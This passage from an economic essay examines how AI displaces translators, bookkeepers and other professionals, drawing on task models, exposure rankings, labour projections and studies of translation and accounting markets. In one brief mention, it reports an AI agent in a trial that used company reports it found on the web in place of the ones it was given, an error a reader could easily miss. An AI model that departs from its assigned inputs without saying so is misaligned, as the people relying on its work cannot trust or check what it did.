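In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, where the qualities of a job's tasks are multiplied, losing a task to AI can make the worker more valuable. The earlier example had five equal tasks, each with quality proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose AI does each task 80% as well as the worker used to.

| Tasks AI does | Output if the worker stays full-time | Hours needed for the original output |
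| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 70% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.3 (AI alone) | AI alone can't reach it |

If a firm dismisses the worker at the last step, its output falls from double its original level to a third. The job is therefore safe until AI gets much better at the last task, provided customers pay for quality. This hopeful reading of the model fits work such as a large lawsuit, where a slightly better argument can be worth millions.

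But the O-ring effect protects a profession only to the extent that its clients will pay for better work, and premise 3 is that many buyers don't want more quality than they already get. For those buyers the last column matters more, and the worker loses half the hours while still doing a task that AI does badly. Some buyers might accept the output of AI alone, at a third of the original quality and almost no cost.

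### Chains of tasks

In most economic models of automation, a firm decides separately whether a person or a machine does each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, and a person checks only the result of the last one. A data scientist might ask AI to fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then read only the report. The firm pays for one check however long the chain is, but a longer chain is more likely to fail at some step.

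Suppose a job has three steps that take a person 60, 20 and 60 minutes. AI always gets the two long steps right, but sometimes gets the short one wrong. Checking AI's work takes 30 minutes, whether it did one step or all three, and a person who finds a bad result redoes the whole job by hand. Giving AI only the short step would take longer than doing it by hand, because the check alone takes 30 minutes. If the person does that step and AI does the other two, the job takes 80 minutes, 20 for the step and 30 for each of two checks. If AI does everything, the person spends 30 minutes on a single check, plus 140 minutes whenever AI gets the middle step wrong. Giving AI the whole job is therefore quicker on average if it gets the middle step right more than about 64% of the time.

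Until AI's success rate at that step reaches 64%, improvements change nothing. At 64%, the whole step passes from the person to the AI, and the average time then falls quickly, to 44 minutes at a 90% success rate. A profession could therefore show little effect from AI for years and then change fast, without any sudden advance in the technology.

The weak point is the assumption that checking a report takes the same effort whether or not AI also chose the data. One agent in Wang and colleagues' trial based its analysis on company reports it found on the web instead of the ones it was given. A reader of the finished analysis could easily miss that, and looking for it means checking the earlier steps too.

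Demirer and colleagues find the pattern they expect in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that AI performs tend to sit next to each other. AI is more likely to do a similar step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. When workflows have the same share of steps that AI could do, AI does less of the work in those where these steps are scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps for one of their two datasets, but the patterns also appear in the other, where practitioners had documented the order.

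The order of tasks matters when comparing professions. A bookkeeper reads a receipt, picks an account, posts the entry and reconciles the total, all at a desk and one after another. A doctor's paperwork alternates with examining and talking to the patient, so the desk tasks don't follow one another without interruption.

### Why firms employ people

Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that jobs could survive even if AI beat people at every task. The argument starts from why firms employ people when they could buy each task separately. In early industrial England, merchants gave wool to weavers in their cottages and paid them by the piece. Factories took over partly because a merchant could write a price per yard into a contract, but could not specify how to set a new machine or train a new worker. Employment solves this problem because the worker accepts a fixed wage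 and agrees to take direction on problems that nobody can specify in advance.

Serôdio argues that even a superhuman AI couldn't write contracts that made employment unnecessary, because a worker's effort and intentions would still be private. Tasks also stay together because splitting them up takes coordination, and because people get better at one task by doing another. He accepts that a job will be automated once AI can do all of its tasks more cheaply, but he thinks that point may come slowly or never.

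His argument explains well why a firm that needs people puts them on a payroll, but it is less convincing as a reason why the firm needs people at all. A manager can also give an AI agent new instructions when something unexpected comes up, and the firm doesn't have to pay for the agent between problems. Someone has to monitor the agent, but one person may be enough where there used to be five.

The argument also implies that people who already work by the piece have the least protection, because their clients have long paid for individual tasks instead of hiring someone to do a job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 28% of interpreters and translators are self-employed (*Interpreters and Translators*), compared with 5% of accountants (*Accountants and Auditors*).

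### Junior posts

Junior employees, like pieceworkers, are given separate tasks with instructions. A senior lawyer who asks a junior to summarise 40 documents has already separated the task from the rest of the case, written instructions and set aside time to read the result. The lawyer can give the same instructions to AI, and would have checked the junior's work anyway.

Say a junior on $40 an hour spends four hours on a draft, and a senior on $150 an hour checks it in 30 minutes. The checked draft costs $235. An AI draft costs $2 and takes the senior 45 minutes to check, for a total of $114.50, so the firm saves about $120. If nobody had checked the junior's work, the human draft would have cost $160 and the firm would save about $45. Existing supervision therefore makes a job cheaper to automate. It also reduces the cost of AI's mistakes, because the senior catches some of them before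 they reach a client.

Senior professionals do more of the work that is hard to hand over to AI, such as calming a client or deciding which question to ask. The main reason to keep juniors is that they become seniors. But a firm that trains them risks losing them to competitors that don't, so it may train fewer than the profession needs.

Serôdio notes that removing a job's easy tasks tends to raise pay and shrink employment, while removing its expert tasks tends to do the opposite. A profession that loses its junior work could therefore end up smaller but better paid, in which case average pay would be a poor guide to how many workers had been displaced.

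### Seven features and a predicted order

Seven features should make displacement come earlier. Work that arrives and leaves as files is easy to hand to AI. Work that is easy to check costs less to review, and if errors do little harm, the ones a reviewer misses matter less. Buyers must be free to use AI without a professional, and displacement is easier where no licensed person has to sign the result or answer for it. Freelance work is easier to cut because clients don't have to dismiss anyone. If demand is inelastic, lower prices won't create enough new work to replace the lost hours.

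In the table, a score of 2 means that a feature mostly favours early displacement, 1 that it partly does, and 0 that it mostly doesn't. The scores are judgements, not measurements. Bookkeeping has its own column because it differs so much from the rest of accounting.

| Feature | Translation | Bookkeeping | Other accounting | Law | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital input and output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
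| Cheap checking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low cost of error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers free to choose AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No licence or personal liability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Freelance or piecework contracts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inelastic demand | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Translators usually receive and return their work electronically, while bookkeepers also handle cash, cheques and paper receipts. Bookkeeping is easier to check because ordinary software can compare the books with the bank's records, whereas checking a translation takes someone who reads both languages. However, a ledger can balance and still have a payment in the wrong category.

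The licensing scores are based on American rules. Translators and bookkeepers generally need no certificate, though most states require one for court interpreters. An accountant must be a Certified Public Accountant to file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but much other accounting needs no licence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lawyers typically need a state licence and doctors can't practise without one. Law scores 1 for buyers' freedom because a client can still draft a contract with AI without calling a lawyer. A chatbot can answer a patient's question about a rash but can't legally write a prescription.

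The demand scores are the least certain. A business needs only one set of books, however cheap bookkeeping gets. In the other professions, cheaper work would probably bring in some clients who now go without, but it is hard to say how many.

Written translation is predicted to lose the largest share of its paid human hours by a given date, followed in order by bookkeeping, the rest of accounting, law, and medicine. Within each profession, junior and unlicensed work should disappear before work that a licensed person has to sign. If lawyers lost a larger share of their hours than bookkeepers, or senior staff lost a larger share than juniors, that would count against premise 5 as stated here.

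Some parts of the order depend on a single row. Without the row for freelance work, bookkeeping moves ahead of translation, and without the row for licences, law ties with the rest of accounting. Medicine comes last whichever single row is left out. Adding up points assumes that a strong feature can make up for a weak one, which isn't always true. If the law requires a doctor's decision, a buyer still needs the doctor, however cheap the checking is.

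### Exposure rankings

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure, and the best-known early ranking for language models is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. It scores a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because it reflects what AI could do in early 2023, but later rankings still build on it.

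Newer rankings use records of what people do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a government list of 332 work activities, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what the AI did. An occupation's score is

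sum over its activities of (completion rate × scope × importance)

Completion is how often the AI finished the user's task, and scope is how often it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation. An activity with a quarter of the job's weight, 90% completion and 60% scope adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135 to the score. Activities that account for less than 0.05% of Copilot use add nothing.

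Interpreters and translators scored highest in Tomlinson and colleagues' ranking, at 0.492. The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% cutoff, and Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using them only for comparison, so 0.492 doesn't mean AI can do 49% of the work. The ranking correlates fairly strongly with that of Eloundou and colleagues (0.73) but hardly at all with wages (0.13).

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if AI could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Computer programmers ranked first, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. For data entry keyers, the figure was 67%.

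The two companies' rankings differ at the top partly because their users differ. Programmers use Claude heavily, while the Copilot data came from a free chatbot for the general public. A holidaymaker who pastes a menu into Copilot adds to the evidence that AI can do translators' work, though nobody would have paid a translator for the menu. Translators' top place therefore fits the predicted order but isn't strong evidence for it.

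Observed exposure reflects some of the obstacles that theoretical scores miss. Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest exposure score to authorising drug refills and sending the details to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered 33%. The gap doesn't show which obstacle is responsible, and the Claude usage data leaves out companies that automate their work with a competitor's model.

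Like other exposure scores, these rankings leave out AI's full cost and the demand for the output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five rankings, including the three above, and lists further gaps. The theoretical rankings are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023. All five also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, whereas in the O-ring model and in Demirer and colleagues' work, tasks depend on one another.

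Anthropic warns about such rankings by citing an earlier, prominent one of jobs that firms could move abroad. It rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total US employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. The comparison below sets the projections against the feature scores. The figure for accountants comes from the previous year's edition, and the figure for medicine covers all healthcare practitioners and technical staff.

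| Occupation | Feature score | Projected change in jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreters and translators | 11 | +2% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 10 | −6% |
| Accountants and auditors | 6 | +5% (2024–34) |
| Legal occupations | 5 | About average |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical staff | 2 | +8% |

The two highest-scoring occupations have the weakest outlook, and healthcare has the strongest. This only modestly supports the predicted order, because the projections combine displacement with everything else that affects jobs. The Bureau expects healthcare to grow mainly because the population is ageing and chronic illness is common. That growth could happen even if AI cut the hours each patient needs.

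Comparing related occupations within a profession is more informative, since they share much of the same demand. Bookkeeping clerks decline while accountants grow. In the 2024–34 edition, the Bureau expected 4% more lawyers but little or no change in the number of paralegals. In both cases the less protected occupation does worse, as premise 5 implies.

The Bureau applies different standards to bookkeeping and translation. In *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, it projects a loss of 85,600 jobs, reasoning that software lets fewer people do the same amount of work. In *Interpreters and Translators*, it says AI can't fully automate many translators' jobs because its translations usually aren't as good as a person's yet. That standard requires human-level quality and leaves out clients who would accept something worse. Its projection for translators also covers interpreters, including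 sign language interpreters, for whom the Bureau expects demand to grow.

Some highly exposed occupations are projected to grow and others to shrink. The Bureau expects computing and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, although Anthropic puts their theoretical exposure at 94%. The News International's *12 jobs AI could wipe out fastest by 2035* (2026) lists projected falls of 34.4% for word processors and typists and 25.5% for data entry keyers. AI isn't the only cause of such declines. The list also includes telemarketers, with a projected fall of 21.4% that the Bureau attributes to the US register of people who refuse sales calls and to the shift to digital media.

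All these figures assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that analysts adjust for new technology only where they find convincing evidence of a change. The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so the projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment. It says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

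The Bureau's record on translators shows how far off such a projection can be. It expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 18% between 2016 and 2026, from 68,200 to 80,300, according to Slator, a language industry publication. It later estimated that the occupation had 78,300 jobs in 2023, close to the projected path, but 73,900 in 2025.

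## Translation

Translation is the clearest test of the cost-threshold argument, because companies bought machine translation for years while it was plainly worse than a translator's work. If only human-level AI could displace workers, translators should have lost almost no work before ChatGPT. Written translation is also first in the order predicted from the seven features, so if translators had kept their hours, that would also be evidence against premise 5.

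### Post-editing

Agencies deal with the gap in quality through post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. ISO 18587, the international standard for this work, distinguishes full post-editing, which aims for a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only for a text that readers can understand. In a light edit, the translator corrects wrong or garbled passages and leaves clumsy ones alone. In the handlebar instructions, this would mean correcting the torque from 50 newton metres to 5 but leaving the awkward sentences in. A client who orders a light edit is knowingly buying the lower standard that premise 3 describes.

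Post-editing pays much less than translation. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said in the Financial Times's *How AI has de-skilled translation* that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator who works between Spanish, English and Estonian said agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half. Hult (2026), in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*, cites the website Boing Boing, which gives typical rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation.

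The effect of a lower rate on a translator's income depends on how much faster the work goes. If someone translates 2,000 words in an eight-hour day at 20 cents a word, and the agency switches to post-editing at 10 cents, they would have to post-edit 4,000 words a day to earn the same amount.

| | Words per day | Pay per day | Hours per 2,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating from scratch | 2,000 | $400 | 8 |
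| Post-editing, twice as fast | 4,000 | $400 | 4 |
| Post-editing, 50% faster | 3,000 | $300 | 5.3 |
| Post-editing, no faster | 2,000 | $200 | 8 |

The agency saves $200 per 2,000 words in all three post-editing cases. If post-editing is twice as fast as translating from scratch, the work takes half the hours and the translator earns the same per day, provided there are enough texts to fill the day. If it is no faster, the work takes just as many hours and the translator's daily pay halves.

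Under Esposito and Zhang's rule, the firm pays for every hour of checking, so bad machine drafts cost it more. When translators are paid by the word, they bear that cost instead, because their fee is the same however bad the draft is. An agency can therefore save money by using machine translation even when it saves no human time. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the FT that post-editing Chinese properly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because he has to read the original and the machine's version side by side. If he is right about his own texts, the machine lowers his pay without passing the argument's cost threshold. This is roughly what one would expect from Merchant's account of employers using AI as leverage.

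Payment by the word also discourages careful checking, since extra time lowers the translator's hourly pay. Many experienced translators told the FT that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking their place. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, though its reports of translators leaving the industry are anecdotal. A real shortage should eventually push rates up, but the FT also hears that more companies are dropping post-editors because they are satisfied with the raw output.

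The translators in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) find uses for AI tools, but they object to agencies that treat the machine's version as mostly finished and leave the translator to "fix" it. The FT contrasts this with software, where AI took over typing out code and left programmers the problem-solving. In translation, AI took over the hard part, working out how to convey the meaning in another language. Under Serôdio's rule, a job that loses its expert tasks tends to pay less but employ more people. Translators' pay has fallen, as the rule predicts, but their employment has not risen.

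### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from before ChatGPT. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a mobile app, using Google searches to measure each area's interest in the tool. Translator employment did worse where people used it more. According to Coconote's summary of the research, *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), 1% more use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator jobs. Frey estimates that machine translation prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from emerging nationwide between 2010 and 2023.

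This comparison could mislead if areas that used Google Translate more were losing translators for some other reason. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects translators' jobs only by changing how much an area uses Google Translate. If the differences in usage that come from this variable still predict fewer jobs, a hidden common cause is less likely. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where Google Translate should make no difference. The result held up in both checks.

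wxrks, a translation technology vendor, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, while the companies that buy most translation go through procurement teams and long contracts. That is a fair description of the industry, and it makes searches a crude measure of what buyers do. But a crude measure usually hides an effect instead of creating one. The national figure of 28,000 is less secure than the local finding. A comparison between areas can't detect a loss that hits all of them equally, and it can miscount when a firm in one city hires a translator in another.

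If the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 78,300 jobs in 2023 is comparable with the one behind Frey's estimate, there would have been about 106,000 without machine translation, over a third more. Employers could have produced this gap without dismissing anyone, by creating fewer new jobs. Many of those who lost out would have become translators but went into something else, so they don't appear in layoff figures. The summary of Frey and Llanos-Paredes's column uses the phrase "a decline in translator employment" for high-use areas, but Frey's wording, that fewer jobs emerged, is safer because an area can fall behind others and still add translators.

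This is why the profession looked healthy for so long. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (April 2023) reported that translation apps hadn't reduced the number of job postings for language professionals. It used data from an OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, which covered vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) asked that question about translators. The jobs did exist, but that doesn't show how many there would have been without machine translation, and vacancy counts also miss much of the freelance work. The Bureau's count has since fallen, so slower growth has turned into decline.

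Machine translation also displaced language work in other occupations. Frey found that employers in areas where it was heavily used posted fewer job advertisements for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the effect was smaller in IT and engineering. A customer service agent who no longer needs Spanish has one fewer task in the job, and so does the bilingual colleague who used to help.

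### Freelancers and employees after ChatGPT

Even the machine translation of the 2010s affected freelance work. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses Google's switch to neural networks in 2016–17 as a natural experiment and finds that the switch reduced the number of human translation jobs on a large online market. The effect was stronger for texts with analytical elements.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, compared ChatGPT's effects on translators and web developers on a freelance platform with clients in more than 180 countries. They matched each group with similar freelancers in construction design, a field ChatGPT barely affected, and followed them from May 2022 to October 2023, excluding the last two months of 2022.

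| | Jobs accepted | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translators | −9.0% | −29.7% |
| Web developers | +6.4% | +66.5% |

The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Before matching, translators had accepted no translation job in about four out of five of the months observed. Qiao and colleagues measure earnings in logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the percentages depend on how they treated months without earnings. Trends before ChatGPT were similar across the groups, which supports the comparison. The effect on the number of translation jobs grew after March 2023, perhaps because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT was good enough.

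Qiao and colleagues explain the contrast with an inflection point in AI's abilities. Improvements in AI help freelancers work faster and win more business until AI reaches that point, after which further improvements take business away. In 2023, ChatGPT could deliver a whole translation but couldn't build a whole website, so it still helped web developers. When the researchers added the release of GPT-4 and eleven more kinds of freelance work to their analysis, some markets went from gains to losses and none went from losses to gains. This fits the theory, though the release of one new model is a limited test of it.

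Later figures from other sources also show a decline in translation work. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Oxford Internet Institute data cited by the FT. In their review of the platform studies, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation.

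Employed translators and interpreters have also lost jobs and relative pay. The FT's analysis, published in June 2026, shows that growth in their number in the US nearly stopped around 2010. The number has fallen markedly in the past five years, and their share of all US employment is down almost 20% from its peak, partly because other occupations have grown. Their pay relative to the national average also peaked around 2010, and translators now typically earn less than the average for the first time. These figures exclude freelancers, who have the least protection, and include interpreters, whom AI has replaced less, so the loss among written translators is probably larger.

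Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely than less experienced ones to leave the market after ChatGPT, which counts against premise 5's prediction that junior workers go first. The FT's interviews suggest this is because experienced translators lose more when their rates halve and may have better options. In China, by contrast, beginners can't get into the profession.

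### China's translation industry

The Translators Association of China released three industry reports at its annual conference in April 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Translators Association of China holds annual conference 2026*). Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University, presented the main figures in a June talk. Companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by machine alone and about 40% by machine with human post-editing (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, Southern Metropolis Daily). Yet China has 6.867 million translation workers, and their number is growing by 0.9% a year.

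If tasks are the same size and post-editing takes half as long as translating, these proportions mean the work took about half the human hours it would have taken without machines. Translation volume would have to double for people to keep all their hours. Some of the machine-only work is probably new, because some clients would never have paid a translator for it, so the true loss is smaller.

The headcount is weak evidence that this growth in volume happened. The industry's output in 2025 was 70.12 billion yuan, according to the Xinhua report *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (余 and 李, 2026). Divided among 6.867 million people, that comes to about 10,200 yuan each, or roughly $1,400 a year. That is too little to live on in a Chinese city, so the count must include many people who translate part-time or whose pay appears in another industry's output. The headcount can therefore rise while paid hours fall.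 Output also shrank in 2025. Peng warns against too much pessimism because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, but those companies' revenue pays for few translators' hours.

Xinhua also reports that AI is clearly replacing junior posts, while experienced staff are becoming scarcer. Buyers are also keener than suppliers to have AI replace people completely, as one would expect from premise 3.

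Four translators interviewed in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) describe falling rates. High-end written work paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters in 2017, and the usual rate is now 150 to 200 or less. Since 2024, agencies have been cutting rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time, and some no longer pay for repeated words. The low-paid jobs where beginners used to learn have dwindled or become post-editing, and clients choose people with years of project experience. Besides AI, the causes include the pandemic, which stopped in-person events in 2020, and foreign companies later scaling back their business in China.

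### Where people kept the work

The usual explanation for the surviving segments is that mistakes there cost too much. Andy Benzo, a legal translator quoted by the American Translators Association, points out that medical translation and interpreting can be a matter of life and death. At 20 cents a word, for example, a human translation of a 500-word patient leaflet costs $100. If a missed dosing error would cost $1 million, unchecked AI is worth using only if it adds fewer than one such error per 10,000 leaflets.

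But high error costs don't protect translators' pay. The translator whose agencies halved their rates works on legal, financial and academic texts, where mistakes are expensive. A contract can wait a day for corrections, so the client can use a cheap machine draft and still have a person check it for errors, but that person is now a post-editor paid half the rate.

Live interpreting is different because nobody can correct a sentence before the listener hears it, so the client has to choose between a human interpreter and unchecked AI. That choice depends on the stakes. Anna, the founder of a Chinese translation company who spoke to 虎嗅网, now concentrates on medical work and charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting. Her company earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, close to what it earned before the pandemic. Smaller events, where a misheard phrase does little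 harm, have switched to automatic subtitles, and interpreting orders overall are down by at least 20%.

A clumsy sentence in a novel injures no one, but the wording is much of what the reader pays for. The acceptable standard for literary translation is therefore close to the professional one, and full post-editing may take nearly as long as a new translation. Peng says that no reputable publisher would directly publish a machine's manuscript. The dispute over Harlequin's French romances suggests that literary translators are less protected where readers buy books mainly for the plot. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes a polarised market, with the cheaper end under threat and continuing demand for excellent translators at the premium end.

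Public bodies defend human translation on grounds other than price. *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?*, a Finnish journal article, collects 14 responses from organisations and specialists, including the European Commission's translation service, the Finnish police's language services and the country's lawyers' association. The respondents call human translators and interpreters indispensable, citing citizens' rights, data security and the need for someone to coin new terms. Many of them provide or teach translation, so their agreement isn't surprising. Their reasons explain why a government might keep paying for translators after AI passes the cost threshold, but they would matter little to a shop.

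AI can worsen interpreters' working conditions even when it doesn't replace them. LanguageLine Solutions, a Californian company that supplies telephone interpreters to hospitals, banks and government agencies, introduced AI scheduling software in 2025. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Sara Ramirez, who interprets Spanish, now gets as little as 15 seconds between calls in busy hours, down from a few minutes. Her break times change, and shifts disappear from her schedule at short notice. If calls last ten minutes, cutting the gap between them from three minutes to 15 seconds lets a company handle the same number of calls with about a fifth fewer paid hours.

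In a survey of 161 LanguageLine workers, most reported high levels of burnout, too little time between calls and frequent back and neck pain. The union that ran the survey is trying to organise the company's interpreters, so the respondents may be unhappier than their colleagues.

### More translation and better-hidden errors

Far more text is translated now than ever before. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for over a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). That would take about 20 million full-time human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day. Nearly all of it is text that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

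Some of this new use is valuable even when the translation is poor. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) reports that after eBay added limited machine translation between English and Spanish in 2014, American exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through the site rose by 17% to 21%. Even a rough translation helped buyers find products more easily. Both sellers and buyers gained, and hardly any translators lost their jobs, because translating millions of short-lived listings by hand would never have been profitable.

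That growth doesn't help translators much, because the machine does the extra work too. More demand for texts that a person still checks could restore their hours. Understanding AI reported in 2023 that services combining a machine with a human checker cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that customers had more documents translated as a result. If checking takes 40% of the time that translating did, the break-even elasticity is about 1.8 by the formula given earlier. Spending on translation would then have to rise by about 50%.

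Actual spending seems to have grown much less. Frey gives the US industry's revenue as $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10%. American consumer prices rose by about 18% over those years, so unless Frey's figures already allow for inflation, real revenue fell. These figures don't measure the elasticity, because many other things affected the industry and not every price fell by 40%. But they show no sign of the surge in spending that translators would have needed, so premise 4 looks sound for this profession so far.

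The better argument for keeping translators is that the remaining errors are harder to see. Olga Beregovaya of the translation company Smartling says in Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026) that models learn mostly from English, so quality drops in less common languages while the output still reads fluently. The mistakes are now in facts and cultural references rather than grammar. Smartling sells AI translation with human help, so she has a commercial interest in keeping humans involved, but translators who check AI output describe the same problem.

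When machine translation was bad, editors could find errors by looking for garbled sentences, and light post-editing could be quick. Now that a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning, the editor has to compare every line with the original, even if only one in a hundred needs correcting. As machine translation improves, the number of corrections therefore falls much faster than the time it takes to find them. A buyer who can't read the target language sees mainly that editors change less and less, and may reasonably wonder why they should still pay for editing.

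Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* gives an example from an article about the difference between "the people" and "the working class". The software produced a free translation instead of a literal one, using the phrase that would normally suit a text about the workers' movement. The sentence read well, but it confused the two terms the article was written to distinguish.

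## Accounting and bookkeeping

Accounts, unlike translations, have some error checks built in. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two totals must match. But the totals still match when a payment is recorded in the wrong category. The cost of checking therefore depends on the kind of mistake, which varies between accounting tasks.

### Six kinds of work

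Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records, such as the books and a bank statement, and explaining the differences. The monthly close finalises a month's figures, including accruals, such as costs the business has incurred but not yet paid. Liability rules vary by country, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Task | How people check it | What an error costs | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
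| Entering and coding transactions | Software compares totals, and a person looks over the categories | Little if someone finds it before the close | The business |
| Reconciliation | The two records must agree, though both may contain the same mistake | A missed payment or an unnoticed fraud | The business |
| Monthly close | An accountant reviews the accruals and compares earlier months | Managers and lenders act on wrong figures | The business and its directors |
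| Tax returns | Software checks the sums, and the tax authority audits a few returns | Unpaid tax, interest and fines | The taxpayer, and sometimes the preparer |
| Audit | Colleagues review the file, and regulators inspect a sample | Investors lose money and may sue | The audit firm, for its opinion |
| Advice | Often nobody does | A missed saving or a bad decision | The client first, and the adviser if negligent |

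The cost of a tax error to a company depends on whether anyone finds it. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) estimate the cost of mistakes in the accounts of invented Brazilian companies, using the country's real fines. For errors that need an accountant's judgement to spot, such as a tax credit the company wasn't entitled to, they take the sum involved, add a 75% fine, and multiply by the chance that the tax authority acts. A R$40,000 error has an expected cost of R$10,500 if that chance is 15%, and R$3,500 if it is 5%. Both probabilities are assumptions, but the calculation shows why a company might accept a riskier return than the tax authority would like.

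### Accountants who already use AI

For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies, with help from a firm that makes AI accounting software. About a tenth of those surveyed used AI in their daily routines, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

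Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) calculates that AI cuts the average monthly close from about 22 days to 14. Heavy users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, and AI users spent more time talking to clients and checking quality.

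AI can hardly account for the whole 55%, because saving 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week leaves room for only about 10% more work. CFO Brew (2025) reports that the number of unique clients didn't differ significantly, so AI users may mostly have dealt with the same clients more often. Busy accountants may also have had more reason to try AI. Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms in their data chose to use it, so they planned an experiment with about 300 accountants. In a small pilot, people randomly given AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

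Experienced accountants gained more from AI. They used it more than others for simple categorisation and less for accruals, where judgement matters. They also tended to step in when the software showed low confidence, while junior staff often accepted those answers, according to Stanford GSB. This fits the earlier argument that good checking takes expertise, and it gives firms another reason to prefer one senior accountant with AI to several juniors with it.

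The study gives some support to critics of premise 4, because AI users billed more hours than non-users. It provides less evidence about clerks. If a dozen accountants each save 3.5 hours of data entry a week, together they save a full-time clerk's work, and the extra hours they bill for advice don't go to the clerk.

### A year of books

In 2025 the research group Penrose tested whether AI could keep a company's books over time. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes the test, AccountingBench, which used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified public accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before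 they had correctly interpreted the source data, and then had difficulty correcting the entries.

A made-up example shows how 1% can become 15%. Suppose new mistakes put the balances out by 1% every month.

| What happens to the mistakes | Error after 12 months |
| --- | --- |
| Each month's error is as likely to be too high as too low | About 3.5% |
| All the errors go the same way | 12% |
| All go the same way, and old errors grow by 5% a month | 15.9% |
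| As above, but a person removes four-fifths of the error at each month-end | 0.25% |

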